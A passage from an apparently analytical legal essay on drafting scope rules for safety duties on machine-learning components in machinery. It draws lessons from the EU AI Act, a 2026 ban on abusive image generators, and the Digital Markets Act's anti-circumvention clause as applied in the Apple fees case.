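A milder alternative is to let providers decide whether their systems are exempt but require them to keep a record. The AI Act does this for some systems on a separate list of high-risk uses, which includes hiring. A provider that considers its system exempt must document its assessment before sale and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can request the assessment. The European Union simplified the registration in 2026 but kept it. Registration doesn't change who loses when the evidence is inconclusive, but it lets the authority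 know that the product exists, whereas nobody could identify the employers that considered themselves exempt from New York's hiring law.

### The image-generation ban as a model

The same 2026 regulation contains a scope rule that doesn't depend on the provider's description alone. Lawmakers banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban's scope was difficult to define because a general image generator may be able to produce such material even if its maker never intended it to.

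Selling such a system is banned if its intended purpose is to produce the material. It is also banned if the system's design, training or capabilities make the material "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and the provider has not put adequate safeguards in place. A provider therefore can't avoid the ban just by forbidding the use in its terms of service if anyone can get the images by typing an ordinary request.

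Adapted to machinery, the rule might read: "These duties apply to a component if its provider intends it to protect people, or if its failure could foreseeably injure someone and no adequate safeguard prevents the injury." This rule would cover B because of its purpose. It would also cover C and D in a cell without a scanner or fence, whatever their makers called them. It would not cover E.

The ban also handles missing evidence fairly well. Its articles don't expressly put the burden of proof on the provider, but a recital treats safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the material. A provider that has never tested its filters would struggle to argue that they are adequate, so it gains little by not testing them.

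Several details would need to change in a machinery rule, which shouldn't require a failure to be "reproducible". An investigator can test an image generator with a thousand requests in an afternoon and see whether the banned output comes back, but a camera that misses one worker in a million may never repeat the mistake while anyone is watching. The rule should treat the failure as given and require an examination of what happens next.

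The reference to the state of the art causes a different problem, because the best available person detector may still be far from good enough to be a worker's only protection. An adequate safeguard for a robot has to meet a fixed target, such as a maximum rate of dangerous failures, even if no learned system on the market can meet it yet.

The ban treats users more leniently than providers. A user breaks it only by using the system for the purpose of making the banned material, so accidental output doesn't count. This purpose test is sensible when the penalty is for misconduct. It would be wrong for a factory that slowly comes to rely on component C without deciding to, because the injury is the same whether or not the reliance was deliberate.

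The limit on technical modification, however, is worth copying. A factory that rewires C to override the emergency stop should be responsible for the result, but if it only switches on a feature that C's maker included, the maker should have foreseen that.

Lawmakers adopted the ban in July 2026, so there is hardly any evidence of how well it works. The terms "reasonably foreseeable" and "adequate" are open to much dispute. A prohibition can work despite some vagueness because its worst cases are obvious, but a manufacturer deciding whether to book an independent check needs more detail, probably in a standard that lists the accepted safeguards for common hazards.

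### Anti-circumvention clauses in technology law

Even a broad clause can be worked around, so some laws add a provision that forbids doing so. Article 13 of the DMA forbids a company to split up its services to stay below the thresholds, as the text in Prighter's *Practices of Gatekeepers that limit contestability or are unfair* shows. It also forbids gatekeepers to undermine effective compliance by any means, whether contractual, commercial, technical or through interface design.

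The prohibition on splitting depends partly on motive, because of the words "in order to circumvent". The general prohibition doesn't mention motive. Franck and Peitz (2023), in *The Digital Markets Act and the Whack-A-Mole Challenge*, propose applying it by looking at effects, in three steps:

1. Work out which effects the original duty is meant to produce or prevent.
2. Work out the effects of the suspicious practice.
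3. Compare the two, and treat the practice as circumvention if the effects are equivalent in light of the duty's purpose.

For example, a gatekeeper is not allowed to stop hotels from offering lower prices on other websites. If a booking platform instead pushes cheaper hotels down its search results, the hotels have much the same reason to keep their prices equal, so Franck and Peitz count this as circumvention. They don't count a switch to advertising revenue as circumvention, because hotels can still set their prices freely and sell elsewhere.

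The same steps work for the change from B to C. The duty is meant to ensure that equipment standing between a worker and the arm is independently checked. If C does the same job in the same cell without a check, the effect is equivalent, and the authority wouldn't have to find evidence, such as an email, of why the brochure was changed. This makes an effects-based clause more useful than the motive tests in tax law.

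An anti-avoidance clause has limits, though. Franck and Peitz argue that the general prohibition shouldn't cover across-the-board fee increases or a complete redesign of a company's business model, partly because that would exceed the powers lawmakers gave the Commission and the courts. By the same reasoning, an authority could probably treat C like B, but it couldn't use the clause to bring D under a rule whose drafters had only protective devices in mind.

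The European Commission's record suggests that the main duties matter more than the provision against circumvention. By April 2026 the Commission had opened seven non-compliance proceedings, according to its *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026). Two had ended in fines, one had closed after Apple made changes, and four were still open. The fines on Apple and Meta were for breaching specific duties in Article 5, not the provision against circumvention in Article 13.

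In the Apple case, Apple had to let app developers direct customers to offers outside the App Store "free of charge". It had charged 17% on most purchases made within seven days of following a link, and some developers also owed €0.50 per installation. In its legal framework, the European Commission relied on that duty and on a gatekeeper's obligation to "ensure and demonstrate compliance". The words "free of charge" left Apple little room to avoid the duty by renaming its fees, and the obligation to demonstrate compliance meant that it couldn't leave all the proof to the Commission.

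The dispute continued after the €500 million fine. Apple "repackaged its fees under new labels", according to the Coalition for App Fairness' *DMA Health Check*. The coalition has an interest in lower fees, but an independent commentator reached a similar view. *Progress at the Expense of Accountability*, a post on Wolters Kluwer's legal blog, reports that Apple had been charging an acquisition fee of 2% and a services fee of 5% to 13%. In August 2026 Apple replaced both with a single 15% commission on linked purchases, or 10% for small businesses. The new standard rate equals the combined maximum of the two old fees. Apple says the changes resolve its disagreements with the Commission, and a Commission spokesperson welcomed them. But the Commission never imposed the periodic penalties it could have, and outsiders have no published decision to challenge.

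The Commission fared better when Apple challenged its decision to treat the versions of the App Store for different devices as one service. The General Court upheld the decision in July 2026 because all the versions connect developers with users, according to Xinhua's *EU court upholds decision designating Apple as gatekeeper under Digital Markets Act* (2026). On that reasoning, the definition of the service may have been enough without the separate prohibition on splitting. To address a software veneer, a machinery rule could likewise count the neural network and the ordinary code that acts on its output as one component.

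Views differ sharply on whether the DMA prevents circumvention. The Commission considers the law fit for purpose, while EDRi's *If the DMA is fit for purpose why are the gatekeepers winning?* describes deliberate circumvention by almost all gatekeepers. In its April 2026 resolution, *Enforcement of the Digital Markets Act*, the European Parliament called for compliance to be judged by its "practical and real-world effects" and asked the Commission to check that companies weren't using security measures as a pretext for keeping rivals out. These disputes involve some of the richest companies in the world, which can afford years of litigation. A camera start-up has less money for litigation but is also much less likely to be investigated.

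An anti-avoidance clause is still worth adding to a safety rule, because it imposes no burden until someone invokes it. It also saves time. Franck and Peitz point out that without Article 13, the Commission would have to investigate each new practice and then update the law's duties, and the company could respond with another variation. The main objection is uncertainty about which arrangements an authority will disregard, so the rule itself should cover the common cases and the clause should be kept in reserve.

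### Combining the clauses

The AI Act applies if a component meets either a purpose test or a failure test, which covers most of the important cases without shifting the burden of proof. Requiring both a technology clause and a failure clause would be narrower, covering only machine-learning components whose failure could injure someone (B, C and D but not E). Ordinary devices such as the light curtain would stay under existing rules. This may be the easiest combination to pass, since it adds no work for companies that don't use AI. It would still leave out opaque software that doesn't meet the law's definition of machine learning.

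A more ambitious design combines the failure clause with a presumption and lighter duties where a verified fallback exists:

"These duties apply to any component whose output can change how a machine moves or whether it stops, unless its provider shows that no reasonably foreseeable failure could injure anyone even without other protection. If a verified and independent function prevents the injury, only the lighter duties apply."

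The lighter duties could be to name the fallback in the instructions, log how often it activates, and repeat the analysis when the component or the fallback changes. The component shouldn't be completely exempt, because someone may later remove or bypass the fallback.

The light curtain would have full duties, which its maker can meet with existing standards. B would also have full duties if it were the only thing that stopped the robot, but it couldn't be sold for that role because nobody can yet show that it works well enough. With a certified scanner as backup, B would have the lighter duties, and so would C. D would have the lighter duties behind a locked fence, but full duties if its choice of path were the workers' only protection. E would fall outside the rules because it has no influence on the arm.

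This design reverses the incentive not to test, because good enough results would let B's maker sell the camera without a scanner. A maker that doesn't run the tests can still sell the camera, but the customer has to buy the scanner too. The US exemption for clinical decision support works similarly, since software loses it if a doctor can't review the basis for a recommendation.

As its critics would say, a broad failure test still catches nearly everything in a modern robot at the first step, but the cost depends largely on how many components then need a full check. Suppose, with invented figures, that a robot has 50 software components and fully checking each one costs €50,000. Checking them all would cost €2.5 million. If one €5,000 analysis shows that 35 can't affect the arm, 12 have a verified fallback and cost €2,000 each, and only three need the full check, the total is €179,000.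 A robot with poorly separated software would cost much more to check, which would at least give its maker a reason to separate the harmless parts from the dangerous ones.

Makers could also exploit the lighter duties. C's maker could write "use only with a certified scanner" in the manual while knowing that many customers don't have one. The rule should therefore accept a technical condition more readily than a written one. For example, the maker could design the software to run only while it receives a signal from a working scanner. Customers could still bypass this check, but they couldn't do so just by failing to read the manual.

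A harder objection is that the combined rule might lead makers to withdraw useful safety aids. The optional braking camera on a wheel loader, for example, would need full verification because it has no verified fallback.

A narrow exception could deal with this. If the loader meets every safety requirement with the camera switched off, the maker would only have to show that the camera's own actions, such as sudden braking, create no unacceptable new danger. The maker would also have to report missed detections and apply for a full assessment after a fixed period, perhaps five years. A robot maker couldn't use the exception to replace a scanner with C, because the cell wouldn't meet the requirements with C switched off.

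The exception would still carry some risk because drivers may watch less carefully once the camera has worked for a year, and tests with the camera off would not detect that. Missed-detection reports would help, but a driver who sees the person in time has little reason to file one. The loader's owner would probably have to compare near misses with the camera on and off, but few owners have enough loaders to get a clear answer.
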